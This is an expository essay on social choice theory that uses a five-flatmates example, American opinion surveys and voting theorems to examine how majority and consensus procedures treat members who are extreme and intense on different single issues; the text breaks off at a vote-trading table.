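# How majority and consensus procedures handle intensely held single-issue preferences

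## Members who are extreme on different issues: terms and a worked example

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. Many groups have to settle several questions at once, as when a party writes a platform, flatmates agree on house rules, or a panel of citizens drafts principles for an AI system. Some of these groups contain members who care a great deal about one question, want something drastic on it, and have mild views on the rest, and that question can differ from member to member. For example, one flatmate wants total silence in the evenings, another wants no meat in the kitchen, and neither has strong feelings about the other's cause.

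Suppose every member of a group is extreme on a different issue. How many real people are like this is a question for surveys. The group's decision could plausibly be extreme on every issue, because each has a champion, or on none, because each champion stands alone. The same people with the same wishes can reach either result, depending on the group's procedure and on how much more each member cares about their own issue than about the others. Working out which result follows requires defining a few terms that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech, and an example small enough to calculate by hand.

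### Position, extremity and intensity

An *issue* (also called a dimension in the technical literature) is one question the group must decide. The *status quo* on an issue is the arrangement that stays in force if the group changes nothing. A member's *position* is what they want on the issue, and its *extremity* is how far it lies from the status quo or from the issue's neutral point. *Intensity* is how much the member would give up on other issues to get their way on this one. A *single-issue member* is someone whose intensity is mostly concentrated on one issue.

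A person can hold an extreme position weakly or a moderate one intensely. Someone who thinks the city should ban all private cars has an extreme position, but he may never have written a letter about it and might drop the idea in exchange for a slightly better bus timetable. A parent who wants a lower speed limit outside one school, and who votes on no other issue, has a moderate position but holds it intensely.

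A purer case of the second kind comes from Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*. Two couples are having coffee after dinner and wonder whether to play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music or sit and chat. Three of them have a preference but don't much care. Mr. Smith is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon, and "cares enormously" that they just sit and chat. That is what they are already doing, so his position has no extremity at all. (Whether his caring so much ought to get him his way is a separate question, which belongs with the adding up of preference strengths.)

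Researchers who measure opinion make a similar distinction. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) describe a person's view of a proposed reform by a single number between −1 and 1. Its sign shows whether the person prefers the reform or the status quo, and its size shows the intensity of that preference, which they tie to how likely the person is to take some action over it that takes time, effort or money, such as voting in a referendum. The number does not capture extremity in the sense used here, since people can only choose between the reform and the status quo. Psychologists use "attitude extremity" to mean how much a person likes or dislikes something, which is closer to intensity.

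The part of the definition about giving something up matters because, if a survey only asks how important each issue is, people can call every issue extremely important without giving anything up. Cavaillé and colleagues worry that some do so out of party loyalty. A question that forces people to trade one issue against another makes this harder. Under their definition, intensity can also change while a person's ideals stay the same. It measures the gap between the reform and the status quo, so it falls if the status quo moves most of the way towards what the person wants.

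### Separable preferences

Preferences are *separable* when what a member wants on one issue does not depend on how the group settles the others. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, use cars to illustrate the difference. A buyer may want to pay for leather seats only if the car also has other luxuries such as heated seats, whereas the number of cup holders is unlikely to affect anyone's desire for safety features. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) describes a city referendum with two proposals, to sponsor a new professional sports team and to build a new stadium. A voter may well want the stadium only if the team comes. Sometimes the dependence runs in only one direction. A shopper in the same paper has a separable preference about burgers, but her preference about buns depends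 on the burgers.

Without separability, it makes little sense to speak of a member's position on a single issue. But even separable positions leave intensity open, as Miller (1992) shows with two issues in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*. To illustrate his argument, suppose Anna lives in a shared flat. She wants a rule of silence after eight in the evening and would rather the flat did not ban meat. Her best outcome is therefore silence and no ban, and her worst is a ban and no silence. But her positions don't determine whether she would rather have both rules or neither. If she prefers both, she cares more about silence than about meat, and if she prefers neither, she cares more about meat.

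Miller then assigns each issue a number for how much the member cares about getting their preferred position on it, and ranks outcomes by the sum of these numbers. Separability alone does not guarantee that suitable numbers exist when there are many issues, so the example below assumes that gains and losses add up across issues.

### Five flatmates and five strict rules

Anna, Ben, Carla, Dan and Ella share a flat that has no house rules, which is the status quo. Each proposes one strict rule. Anna wants silence after eight, Ben wants no meat in the kitchen, Carla wants the whole bathroom scrubbed every day, Dan wants no disposable plastic, and Ella wants no shoes past the front door. They can adopt any combination of the rules, from none to all five.

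Each member gains *b* if the flat adopts their own rule and loses 1 for each of the other four that it adopts, so *b* is the number of unwanted rules that would exactly cancel the benefit of their own. The example uses two values of *b* throughout. At *b* = 3, a member who gets their own rule still comes out ahead with two unwanted rules and breaks even with three. At *b* = 6, they come out ahead even with all four. The members' positions and the extremity of those positions are the same in both cases, and only the intensity of their preferences differs.

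If the flat adopts *k* rules, a member whose own rule is among them ends up with *b* − (*k* − 1), and a member whose rule is not among them ends up with −*k*:

| Rules adopted | Own rule included, *b* = 3 | Own rule included, *b* = 6 | Own rule left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| 5 | −1 | 2 | – |

When the flat adopts all five strict rules, each member gains *b* from their own rule and loses 1 from each of the other four, for a total of *b* − 4. That total is −1 at *b* = 3 and +2 at *b* = 6, so everyone is better off than with no rules only if *b* exceeds 4. With *n* members and a rule for each, the threshold is *n* − 1, so members of a larger group must care more about their own rules for everyone to gain from the full set.

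This compares only two of many outcomes. At *b* = 6, Anna prefers all five rules to none, but she would much rather have only her own rule, which is worth 6 to her, than all five, which are worth 2. At *b* = 3, she would lose from all five but still gain from any three that included hers.

For the threshold, it is enough that each member would separately prefer all five rules to none, so nobody has to weigh Anna's feelings against Ben's. Adding the members' gains together requires the stronger assumption that those gains can be compared. Cavaillé and colleagues note a similar difficulty with their own survey tool, since two people who give a proposal the same score may not care about it equally.

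Everyone prefers all five rules to none when *b* is above 4, which is when each member cares more about their own issue than about the other four put together. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025), which also uses flatmates as an example, has each voter spread a total weight of 1 over the issues and prefer the outcome that agrees with them on issues of greater total weight. Rescaled in this way, a member's own issue in the running example has weight *b*/(*b* + 4). This is about 0.43 at *b* = 3 and 0.6 at *b* = 6, and it exceeds one half exactly when *b* exceeds 4.

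Baharav and colleagues distinguish weights that each voter chooses from a single set of weights that a policy-maker fixes for everybody. Only the first kind can describe this flat, because each of the five flatmates puts most of their weight on a different issue. Jones and colleagues simplify further by giving every issue a weight of 1 for every voter. This corresponds to *b* = 1, where no member is single-issue and the full set of rules would leave each flatmate with −3.

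Economists know this kind of example from public spending. *No Free Lunch*, an economics textbook, has a table of five congressional districts in which a project such as a veterans' hospital or a highway brings $5 to its own district and costs each of the other four $2. In units of that $2 cost, *b* is 2.5. One such project in every district would leave each district $3 worse off, even though each would get a project it wanted. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Riker and Brams study a similar case among legislators, where gains to some members impose costs on others and all of them can end up worse off.

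### The same example on a scale from 0 to 10

House rules usually come in degrees, such as two meatless days a week or quiet hours that start at eleven. The graded version of the example therefore replaces each yes-or-no rule with a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is no restriction (still the status quo) and 10 is the full strict rule. Each member has an *ideal point*, the combination of positions they would like best, and judges any other combination by its distance from that point. Here each member's ideal point is 10 on their own scale and 0 on the other four.

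The loss is the squared distance from the ideal, with weight *w* on the member's own issue and 1 on the others. If a member's own scale ends up at *x* and the other four at *y*₁ to *y*₄, then

loss = *w*(10 − *x*)² + *y*₁² + *y*₂² + *y*₃² + *y*₄²

Under the status quo every scale is at 0 and the loss is 100*w*. With all five strict rules in force the member's own term vanishes and the other four add up to 400. So each member prefers the five strict rules to the status quo only if *w* exceeds 4, which is the same threshold as before. As long as the scales can only stand at 0 or 10, the two versions are in fact the same example, with *w* in the place of *b* and every number multiplied by 100. The graded version adds the outcomes in between:

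| Where all five scales stand | Loss to each member, *w* = 3 | Loss to each member, *w* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (status quo) | 300 | 600 |
| 5 | 175 | 250 |
| 10 (all strict rules) | 400 | 400 |

At *w* = 3, everyone loses from five strict rules but gains from five half-strict ones, because loss grows with the square of distance. Moving someone else's scale from 0 to 1 adds only 1 to a member's loss, while moving it from 9 to 10 adds 19. On the member's own scale, the first step up from 0 helps most, cutting the loss by 19*w*. Squaring is an assumption about how people feel, and it favors compromise. If loss were proportional to distance, five half-strict rules would bring each member exactly half the gain or loss of five strict ones, so at *w* = 3 everyone would lose from them too.

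Squared distance also makes intensity depend partly on extremity. A member with the high weight of 6 but a moderate ideal of 3 gains 6 × 9 = 54 when that scale moves from the status quo to their ideal. A member with a weight of only 1 but an ideal of 10 gains 100. The running example avoids this problem because all five ideals lie at 10, so a higher *w* always means a more intense member.

### Two variants that change the answer

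Both versions assume that four people mildly dislike each rule, and the threshold depends heavily on that. If the others were instead indifferent to every rule, as flatmates who take their shoes off anyway would be to Ella's, adopting all five would leave each member with *b*, and everyone would gain however small *b* is. More generally, if each unwanted rule makes a member worse off by *c*, everyone gains only if *b* exceeds 4*c*.

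Opponents can also be as intense as supporters. If Ben practises the trumpet at night, for example, Anna's rule costs him *b* instead of 1. Suppose every rule has one such opponent, and each flatmate strongly opposes one rule. The full set of rules then leaves each member with *b* − *b* − 3, which is −3 whatever the value of *b*, so stronger preferences cannot make the five rules good for everyone. The strong opponents could also be five extra people, each strongly against a different rule and mildly against the rest. The original five would still end up with *b* − 4 each, but the newcomers would end up with −*b* − 4 each and would be worse off the more everybody cared.

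## How common such members are

Each of the five flatmates has one extreme position, cares far more about it than about the other rules, objects only mildly to what the others want, and would accept some unwanted rules to get the one they want. Researchers have mostly studied these traits one at a time. Most of the evidence comes from American political surveys, and it is much better on how extreme people's positions are than on how much they care about them.

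### Extreme positions that cancel out

Political scientists often combine a person's answers to many policy questions into a single left–right score. Most Americans look moderate on such scores. David Broockman argued in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2016) that these scores only measure how consistently a person takes liberal or conservative positions. Someone who wants open borders and also wants to bar gay people from teaching in public schools gets a score in the middle, although both positions are extreme.

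A single-issue member would be just as easy to miss. If twelve issues each have a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the moderate option, someone who picks 7 on one issue and 4 on the other eleven averages 4.25.

In his dissertation, *Public Opinion and Political Representation* (2015), Broockman therefore asked about twelve issues separately and wrote seven concrete policies for each. Option 3 is the usual Democratic position, option 5 is the usual Republican position, and option 4 lies between them. Options 1, 2, 6 and 7 go further than most politicians in either party. On guns, for example, the options run from a ban on all firearm sales to a requirement that some civilians, such as teachers, own a gun.

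In Broockman's national survey of April 2013, about 45% of people took a position more extreme than either party's on the typical issue, and 18% chose the moderate option. Yet most people's average across the twelve issues was close to 4. Broockman also gave everyone a conventional left–right score based on 21 yes-or-no questions. People in the middle of that score supported about as many extreme policies as people at its ends.

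"Extreme" here means further out than the parties, which isn't quite the same as far from the status quo. For example, one option counted as extreme on Medicare, the public health insurance program for the elderly, is to spend more on it and keep its structure. The 45% therefore probably overstates extremity in the sense used for the flatmates. Even so, a person who goes beyond the parties on 45% of twelve issues does so on five or six of them, whereas Anna has one drastic wish and otherwise prefers things as they are.

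### Whether the middle is real

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Moderates*, replied that many people who look moderate do hold centrist views. They agree that a middling score can have several causes, and they built a statistical model to separate three groups: people whose views fit a point on the left–right line, people whose views are genuine but don't fit the line, and people who answer as if at random.

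The model can distinguish centrists from people who click carelessly by using patterns in each person's answers to at least twenty questions. For example, one question proposed abolishing the minimum wage and another proposed raising it to $15 an hour. A centrist should reject both, while a person clicking carelessly will sometimes support both, even though they contradict each other.

Fowler and colleagues applied it to 285,485 respondents, nearly all from a large academic survey of American voters between 2012 and 2018. They estimated that 72.8% fit the left–right line, about a fifth had genuine views that did not fit it, and 6.5% were inattentive. Among people with middling scores, those who fit the line usually made up a little over half.

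Fowler and colleagues then checked for extreme positions on questions they had kept out of the model. They counted a position as extreme if fewer than 35% of respondents took it. The centrists on the line held fewer such positions than consistent liberals and conservatives, and the inattentive group gave the most. Fowler and colleagues suggest that Broockman's extreme moderates may partly be careless respondents. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, since Broockman removed everyone who failed an attention check at the start, and over 97% of the rest passed a second one. But respondents can read a question carefully and still have no settled opinion about it.

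Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) criticized the model in a reply also titled *"Moderates"*. The model allows people to stand anywhere along the left–right line, but it gives everyone in the second group the same underlying pattern of views. If that pattern is libertarian, with conservative views on the economy and liberal ones on social questions, people with the opposite mix don't fit it, and the model tends to put them near the middle of the line instead. The flatmates would pose the same difficulty, because no two of them want the same rule.

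Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 15,000 survey respondents to see how much this matters. A third of them had unrelated views on fifteen topics. The model should have put that third in the second group, but it placed three-quarters of them on the left–right line. This makes the 72.8% hard to rely on, though a simulation can't supply the true figure for real voters.

### What the answer scale and random error do

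The disagreement arises partly because the two sides asked different kinds of questions. A yes-or-no question about a $15 minimum wage doesn't distinguish opponents who want $12 from those who want no minimum wage at all. Broockman and Lauderdale point out that researchers can identify moderates from such answers only by assuming that a person's views on other issues are a good guide to their view on this one, which is what the two sides dispute.

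Broockman's seven options avoid this, but random error on them makes the public look more extreme than it is, because four of the seven lie beyond the parties' positions and only one is moderate. A person who picked at random would choose an option beyond the parties 57% of the time and the moderate option 14% of the time, which is not very far from the 45% and 18% that he found.

The best check is to ask the same people again, as Broockman did with 515 respondents about two months apart. The correlation between a person's two answers on the same issue averaged 0.56 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), while the correlation between answers on different issues averaged 0.13. Neither random clicking nor a single underlying ideology measured with error would produce such a gap.

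He also counted only the more moderate of each person's two answers, the most cautious reading of the data, and 34% were still more extreme than either party's position. If about 45% of answers in each round were that extreme and each person's two answers were unrelated, only about 20% would have been that extreme both times. So much of the extremity seems to be real, and on a typical issue perhaps a third of Americans consistently hold a position more extreme than either party's.

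The correlation of 0.13 is also the best support here for treating the flat's five issues as separate. People's views on guns are a poor guide to their views on health care, so the champions of different causes will often be different people. However, the correlation does not show that preferences are separable, because two issues can be uncorrelated across a population even if each person's wish on one depends on how the group settles the other. Fowler and colleagues also found that fewer people fell outside their model when it had two dimensions instead of one, and they suggest that many people are liberal on economic policy and conservative on social policy. If so, views on some issues are linked, and a group with five issues may have fewer than five independent disagreements.

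According to the polling newsletter Strength In Numbers (2026), a newer survey by the firm Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal political party rather than choose from fixed options. A language model then sorted the answers into groups. Most people who called themselves moderates fell outside the centrist group and were placed on the left, on the right, among people hostile to the political system, or among people mainly concerned about affordability. The groups depend on how the language model sorted the answers, so this is weaker evidence than a repeated survey. But a wish for a party that concentrates on the cost of living is closer to a priority than to a position, and the surveys of positions leave out priorities.

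### Groups that care about one issue

Broockman distinguishes extremity from intensity, and his data give some reason to think that people often have one without the other. People who knew more about politics chose extreme policies less often than those who knew less. Their answers were also more stable, with an average correlation of 0.63 between the two rounds, compared with 0.48 for the less knowledgeable half. Some of the extreme answers therefore probably come from people who have given the subject little thought. Political knowledge is only a rough stand-in for caring about an issue, but members who are both extreme and intense, as the flatmates are, must be rarer than the figures on positions alone suggest.

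The idea that people care about different issues goes back to Philip Converse's 1964 essay on belief systems. Converse argued that most Americans' opinions don't form a coherent ideology, but he allowed that a person without one could still have firm views on a particular subject. He called the people with firm views on a subject its *issue public*.

Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, found that the American public is made up of many small issue publics, each passionately concerned about a single issue, and that most people belong to very few of them. Which ones they join depends on their self-interest, the social groups they identify with and the values they cherish. People think often about the policy views that matter to them, and those views resist change, stay stable for years and strongly influence their choice of presidential candidate.

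This is the closest that survey research comes to the case of the flatmates. But Krosnick measured how personally important people consider an issue, not what they would give up for it. Surveys that give people a limited number of votes to divide among issues are a stricter test. Newer measurements suggest that issue publics exist but are smaller and more narrowly focused than researchers had assumed.

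Small issue publics change the arithmetic of the example. Suppose a sixth flatmate, Finn, moves in. He has no cause of his own and mildly dislikes all five rules. The original five still gain from the full set whenever *b* exceeds 4, since that threshold depends on the number of rules. Finn loses 5 however much the others care. In a large population most people are in Finn's position on most issues, and anyone who belongs to no issue public at all is in his position on every one. Adopting every group's strict rule can then make all the enthusiasts better off without being good for everybody. (Small intense groups sometimes get their way regardless, through packages and vote trading.)

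Issue publics are also a reason to doubt that opponents' preferences are mild. Members share a concern about the issue but can be on opposite sides of it. Self-interest, one of Krosnick's three sources of importance, often makes people on both sides care. A noise rule matters to both the light sleeper and the trumpet player because both have to live with it. The variant in which Ben practises at night may therefore be closer to many real disputes than the basic example.

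### People who refuse to trade

The number *b* is how many unwanted rules each member's cause is worth to them. Some people would reject the idea that any number of unwanted rules could matter as much as their cause.

The psychologist Linda Skitka uses the term *moral conviction* for the belief that a position is a matter of right and wrong rather than of taste or convention. Two people can hold the same position equally strongly while only one of them sees it as a moral matter. Skitka and her colleagues found that moral conviction made a difference even after they accounted for how extreme, important and certain a person's attitude was. People with strong moral convictions wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them. In groups with mixed opinions, they were less cooperative and had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling the dispute. Any comparison of procedures should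 therefore consider that some members may not accept one in the first place.

Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, studied *sacred values*, which people treat as too important to weigh against ordinary goods such as money. In one experiment, he and his colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a sick child and saving the hospital a large sum. Participants thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the child. When he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock also found that people often resist such trades less when the trades are described differently, for instance as a way to save other lives, so a refusal to trade isn't always final.

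Offering compensation can increase opposition. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each deal required a concession on something many participants held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some versions added a material benefit, which increased anger and support for violent opposition among participants who held the issue sacred. Opposition fell when the other side also gave up something it held sacred. The participants were in a long and violent conflict, and the experiments don't show how often people feel this way about a zoning rule or a party platform.

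In the flat, the effect of a refusal to trade depends on whether the person refusing supports or opposes the rule. If Ben thinks that eating meat is wrong and would accept any number of other rules to keep it out of the kitchen, his *b* is very large, and he prefers all five rules to none. But if Dan's religion requires him to cook meat on feast days, no set of favorable rules will make up for Ben's ban, so the full set can never be good for everyone.

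The backfiring offers are harder to represent in the example, which assumes that gains and losses add up. Under that assumption, offering Ben a larger room could only make him more willing to drop his rule. If he sees the offer as a bribe, he becomes less willing, which no value of *b* can describe. The graded version has a similar problem because it assigns the most value to the first steps towards a strict rule. Two meatless days a week may be worth almost nothing to someone who thinks that any meat in the kitchen is wrong.

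## Majority voting on one issue at a time

In an ordinary majority vote, someone who would never give up their cause has as much influence as someone who would drop it for a larger room. Suppose the five flatmates vote separately on each strict rule. Each rule has one supporter and four opponents, so all five rules lose by four votes to one, whatever the value of *b*. The flat stays without rules, even though every member is extreme on one issue.

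Groups often vote on one issue at a time because it is easy. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, point out that 17 yes-or-no proposals can combine into 131,072 outcomes. Most people can answer 17 questions, even though nobody could rank all of those outcomes.

### May's theorem

*A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952) proves that when a group chooses between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result for every possible set of votes, even if that result is a tie. It must treat all voters alike (*anonymity*) and both options alike (*neutrality*). Finally, if an option is tied or ahead and a voter shifts towards it, it must win (*positive responsiveness*).

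The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If two flatmates vote for Anna's rule, two vote against it and one abstains, swapping "yes" and "no" leaves the counts unchanged, so by neutrality the result must be a tie. If the fifth flatmate then votes yes, positive responsiveness means the rule passes. Every other majority follows from a tie in the same way, one vote at a time.

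May's model leaves out intensity before any of these conditions apply, because each person's input is 1, 0 or −1, for preferring one option, being indifferent or preferring the other (Hansen 2009, *Kenneth O. May*). Anna's input on her own rule is 1 whether *b* is 3 or 6. If members could report any number, a group could add up the numbers and still treat all voters equally and both options equally, so majority rule would no longer be the only rule to qualify. May's theorem is therefore a good argument for majority voting when a group can't measure strength of preference or has decided to disregard it, but it doesn't show that a group should disregard it.

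Giving people unequal votes would let the result reflect intensity, but it conflicts with May's conditions. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, notes that weighted voting violates anonymity, and that a two-thirds requirement violates neutrality because it favors the status quo. If each flatmate had five votes on their own rule and one on every other rule, all five rules would pass by five votes to four. This seems fair across the five rules, but it violates anonymity on each one because the result depends on who casts which ballot.

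A practical reason to disregard intensity is that members can lie about it. If the flat took account of *b*, Anna could claim hers was 100. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin showed that strategy-proofness, anonymity, neutrality and a few other conditions also single out majority rule wherever any voting rule can meet them all.

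### The median on one scale

For house rules that come in degrees, the equivalent of the majority's choice is the median member's favorite position. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that this position beats every other in a majority vote if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are *single-peaked*. Preferences are single-peaked when each member has one favorite position and likes other positions less the further they lie from it in either direction.

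Suppose the flatmates want 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 on the noise scale, so the median is 3. If someone proposes 5 instead, the flatmates at 0, 1 and 3 vote against it. If someone proposes 2, those at 3, 6 and 10 vote against it.

The member at 10 gains nothing by claiming to want 50, because the middle position would still be 3. She could move the median only by claiming to want less than 3, which would move it away from her. By contrast, *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) notes that a single strategic voter can manipulate an average at will. The average of these five positions is 4, and the member who wants 6 could raise it to 6 by claiming to want 16.

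Rules other than the ordinary median also have this protection. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin described all the strategy-proof rules on a single scale that depend only on members' favorite positions. Those that treat members alike add fixed imaginary votes, called *phantom voters*, to the real ones and take the median of them all.

In the running example, each scale has one vote for 10 and four for 0. Adding two phantoms at each end leaves the result at 0. But if all four phantoms are at 10, five of the nine votes are for 10, and the flat gets the full strict rule on every issue. Anna still can't gain by exaggerating, but only because she already has everything she wants on noise. So a strategy-proof rule can produce extreme or moderate results, depending on where the group puts the phantoms.

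### Several scales at once

*Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (Border and Jordan, 1981) extends Moulin's result to several issues. One of its cases, which uses squared distances and a separate weight for each issue, matches the graded version of the flat.

They proved that if a strategy-proof rule respects unanimity (the group chooses any ideal point that all members share), it must settle each issue separately and depend only on the members' ideal points, not on the weights. Such a rule therefore can't give the flat one result at *w* = 3 and another at *w* = 6, because the ideal points are the same in both cases.

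This is a serious obstacle for any group that wants both to account for intensity and to get honest answers. It is limited, though, because the theorem covers only rules under which no misreport could ever help anyone. The theorem also assumes separable preferences. Border and Jordan show that if members' wishes on one issue can depend even slightly on another, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which one member always gets their ideal point.

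The best-known rule that passes their test takes the median on each issue separately. In the flat, this rule gives 0 on all five scales.

### What separate votes cost

Each flatmate wins four of the five votes. But at *b* = 6, each would be better off by 2 if every vote had gone the other way, because the one vote they lose matters more to them than the four they win combined.

An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Having no rules is efficient in the flat as long as *b* is below 4, because adopting only some of the rules would hurt whoever is left out, and adopting all five would hurt everybody. Above 4, having no rules is inefficient, and everyone would choose the full set of rules over none in a vote on the whole package.

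In the graded version, the problem appears even when members care equally about every issue. With all scales at 0, the median outcome, each member is 10 away from their ideal point. With all scales at 2, the distance is √(8² + 4 × 2²), or about 8.9, so all five prefer 2 to the median outcome. Greater intensity widens the gap. The common level that suits everyone best is 10*w*/(*w* + 4), which is 2 at *w* = 1, about 4.3 at *w* = 3, and 6 at *w* = 6.

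This result also depends on squaring the distances. If loss were proportional to distance, everyone would prefer to stay at 0 unless *w* exceeded 4.

Phantom voters can solve the problem in the example. With four of them at 2 on every scale, the outcome is 2 on every issue, and nobody can gain by exaggerating. But the group has to choose the phantoms' positions before it knows what members want. If each flatmate wanted 0 on their own scale and 10 on the others, the same phantoms would still produce 2, although all five would prefer 8. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Euclidean and Manhattan Space* (2020) cites a result by Peters and colleagues that, when members judge outcomes by straight-line distance and there are three or more issues, no rule that treats members alike is both strategy-proof and always efficient.

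For yes-or-no issues, Özkal-Sanver and Sanver traced the inefficiency to the *paradox of multiple elections*, in which the combined result matches nobody's complete ballot. The flat is an example, since every flatmate voted for one rule and nobody voted against all five. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver proved that a voting rule guarantees an efficient result only if that result always matches at least one member's complete ballot. If it matches Anna's, she has her first choice, and any change would make her worse off. If it matches nobody's, every member has lost on at least one issue, and each might care more about that issue than about all the others combined.

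With two issues and an odd number of voters, majority voting guarantees an efficient result, because at least one voter must be in the majority on both issues. With three or more issues, no rule that treats voters alike and decides each issue separately can guarantee this.

Treating voters unequally hardly helps. *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (Benoît and Kornhauser, 2009) describes a local election for sheriff, judge and fire chief. Each of the three voters gets their preferred candidate for two posts but cares most about the third, and all three would prefer the losing candidates. Benoît and Kornhauser prove that with three or more posts, the only way to fill them separately and always get an efficient result is to let one voter decide everything. In the flat, if Anna decided everything, the result might be silence after eight and no other rules, which would be efficient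 only because any change would make her worse off.

Separate votes therefore can't be expected to be efficient in every case, but these theorems don't show how often they fail. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver note that if members give every issue equal importance, issue-by-issue majority voting is efficient because it minimizes the total number of disagreements between the members and the outcome. How much the problem matters in practice depends on how many people resemble the flatmates, and the survey evidence suggests that people whose views are both extreme and intensely held are fairly rare.

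### Majorities that lose most of their votes

Issue-by-issue voting can also disappoint a majority when nobody cares about one issue more than another. Miller illustrates this with five voters and three issues:

| Issue | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | yes | yes | yes | no | no | passes 3–2 |
| Y | yes | yes | no | yes | no | passes 3–2 |
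| Z | yes | yes | no | no | yes | passes 3–2 |
| Votes won | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

All three proposals pass, but voters 3, 4 and 5 each lose two votes out of three. This is an example of *Anscombe's paradox*, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a majority of voters are on the losing side of a majority of issues. It happens here because a different majority wins each vote. Voters 1 and 2 are in all three majorities, while each of the others is in only one.

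Now suppose that the same people choose between two parties, one promising all three proposals and the other promising none. Each votes for the party they agree with on more issues. The party with the popular position on every issue loses by three votes to two, an example of *Ostrogorski's paradox*. *Notes on Ostrogorski's paradox* (Shelley, 1994) concludes that this party can avoid such a defeat by revising its positions. In Miller's table, it could drop its popular promise on Z. Voters 3 and 4 would then agree equally with both parties, and if both abstained, it would win by two votes to one.

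Under Carl Wagner's *rule of three-fourths*, described in *The Price of Majority Support* (2022), Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the winning side's share of the vote, averaged over all issues, is at least three-quarters. Each voter wins or loses on each issue, and under this condition at most a quarter of these results are losses. The paradox requires more than half of the voters to lose on more than half of the issues, which would make more than a quarter of the results losses. In Miller's table the average majority is only 60%.

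*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) mentions another result, from Laffond and Lainé, that the paradox can't occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41.4% of the issues.

The flat passes both tests. Its average majority is 80%, and any two flatmates disagree on two rules out of five, or 40%. Passing them does not prevent the unanimous regret at *b* = 6, because both tests give every issue equal weight, however much it matters.

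### When voters weight issues differently

Baharav and colleagues studied Anscombe's paradox when voters give issues different weights. The paradox is limited if all voters use the same weights, because there is always a proposal that has at least as many supporters as opponents and agrees with the separate majorities on issues that together carry more than half of the total weight.

Weights that differ from person to person are harder to handle. When they do, Baharav and colleagues count the majority on each issue by weight instead of by number of people. At *b* = 6, Anna puts 0.6 of her weight on silence and the other four people each put 0.1 on opposing it, so her rule passes by 0.6 to 0.4. The other four rules pass by the same margin. At *b* = 3, the count is about 0.43 to 0.57, and every rule fails. If the only choices are all the rules or none, everyone gets the result they prefer in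 both cases.

Weighting votes by how much each voter cares about an issue can still produce an outcome that a majority rejects. The following example fits a general method that Baharav and colleagues give for constructing such cases. Suppose nine people vote on two proposals. Everyone wants the second. Four people want the first and each put 0.875 of their weight on it, while five oppose it and each put 0.56 of their weight on it. By weight, the first proposal passes by 3.5 to 2.8. But the five opponents, who are a majority, each have more than half their weight on that proposal, so they will reject any combination that includes it.

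In this example, a combination that survives a vote must go against the weighted majority on an issue with 70% of the group's total weight. As a single issue takes up more of the group's attention, that figure can come arbitrarily close to 100%. When members' causes are spread evenly over five issues, as in the flat, each issue has an average weight of 0.2 and the worst possible figure is 60%. So this procedure works worst when single-issue members care about the same issue and disagree about it.

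A weighted form of Wagner's rule also holds. If the average majority, measured by weight, is at least three-quarters, Anscombe's paradox can't occur. In the flat at *b* = 6 that average is 0.6, so the rule doesn't apply, but the paradox still doesn't occur.

### When the majority is extreme

Issue-by-issue majority voting does not moderate an extreme majority. If Carla, Dan and Ella all want 10 on the plastic scale and the other two want 0, the median is 10 and the flat bans disposable plastic. The ban passes by three votes to two even if each supporter gains only 1 from it and Anna, who depends on disposable medical supplies, loses 6.

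Members who each hold only one extreme position can't produce this result on many issues. If three of the five flatmates want to ban plastic, only two are left to support any other strict rule, which is too few to win. In a group of any size, at most one issue can have an extreme majority, because any two majorities share a member, who would need to hold two extreme positions. For the flat to adopt all five strict rules by separate votes, its members would need at least fifteen extreme positions in total, an average of three each.

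Many people hold several extreme positions. In Broockman's survey, about 45% of Americans took a position more extreme than either party's on a typical issue. That figure includes people at both ends of the scale, who together are still less than a majority. The median answer on such an issue would therefore fall between the two parties' positions, though it could be far from the status quo.

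## Packages of issues and vote trading

Three of the five strict rules can pass as a package, although none can pass alone. Suppose *b* = 3 and Anna calls a single vote on silence after eight, no meat and the daily bathroom scrub. She, Ben and Carla each gain 3 from their own rule and lose 1 from each of the other two, so they vote yes. Dan and Ella would lose 3 each, so they vote no. The package passes three to two, although the members' gains and losses add up to −3.

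| Outcome at *b* = 3 | Anna | Ben | Carla | Dan | Ella | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anna's, Ben's and Carla's rules | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Anna's and Ben's rules | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
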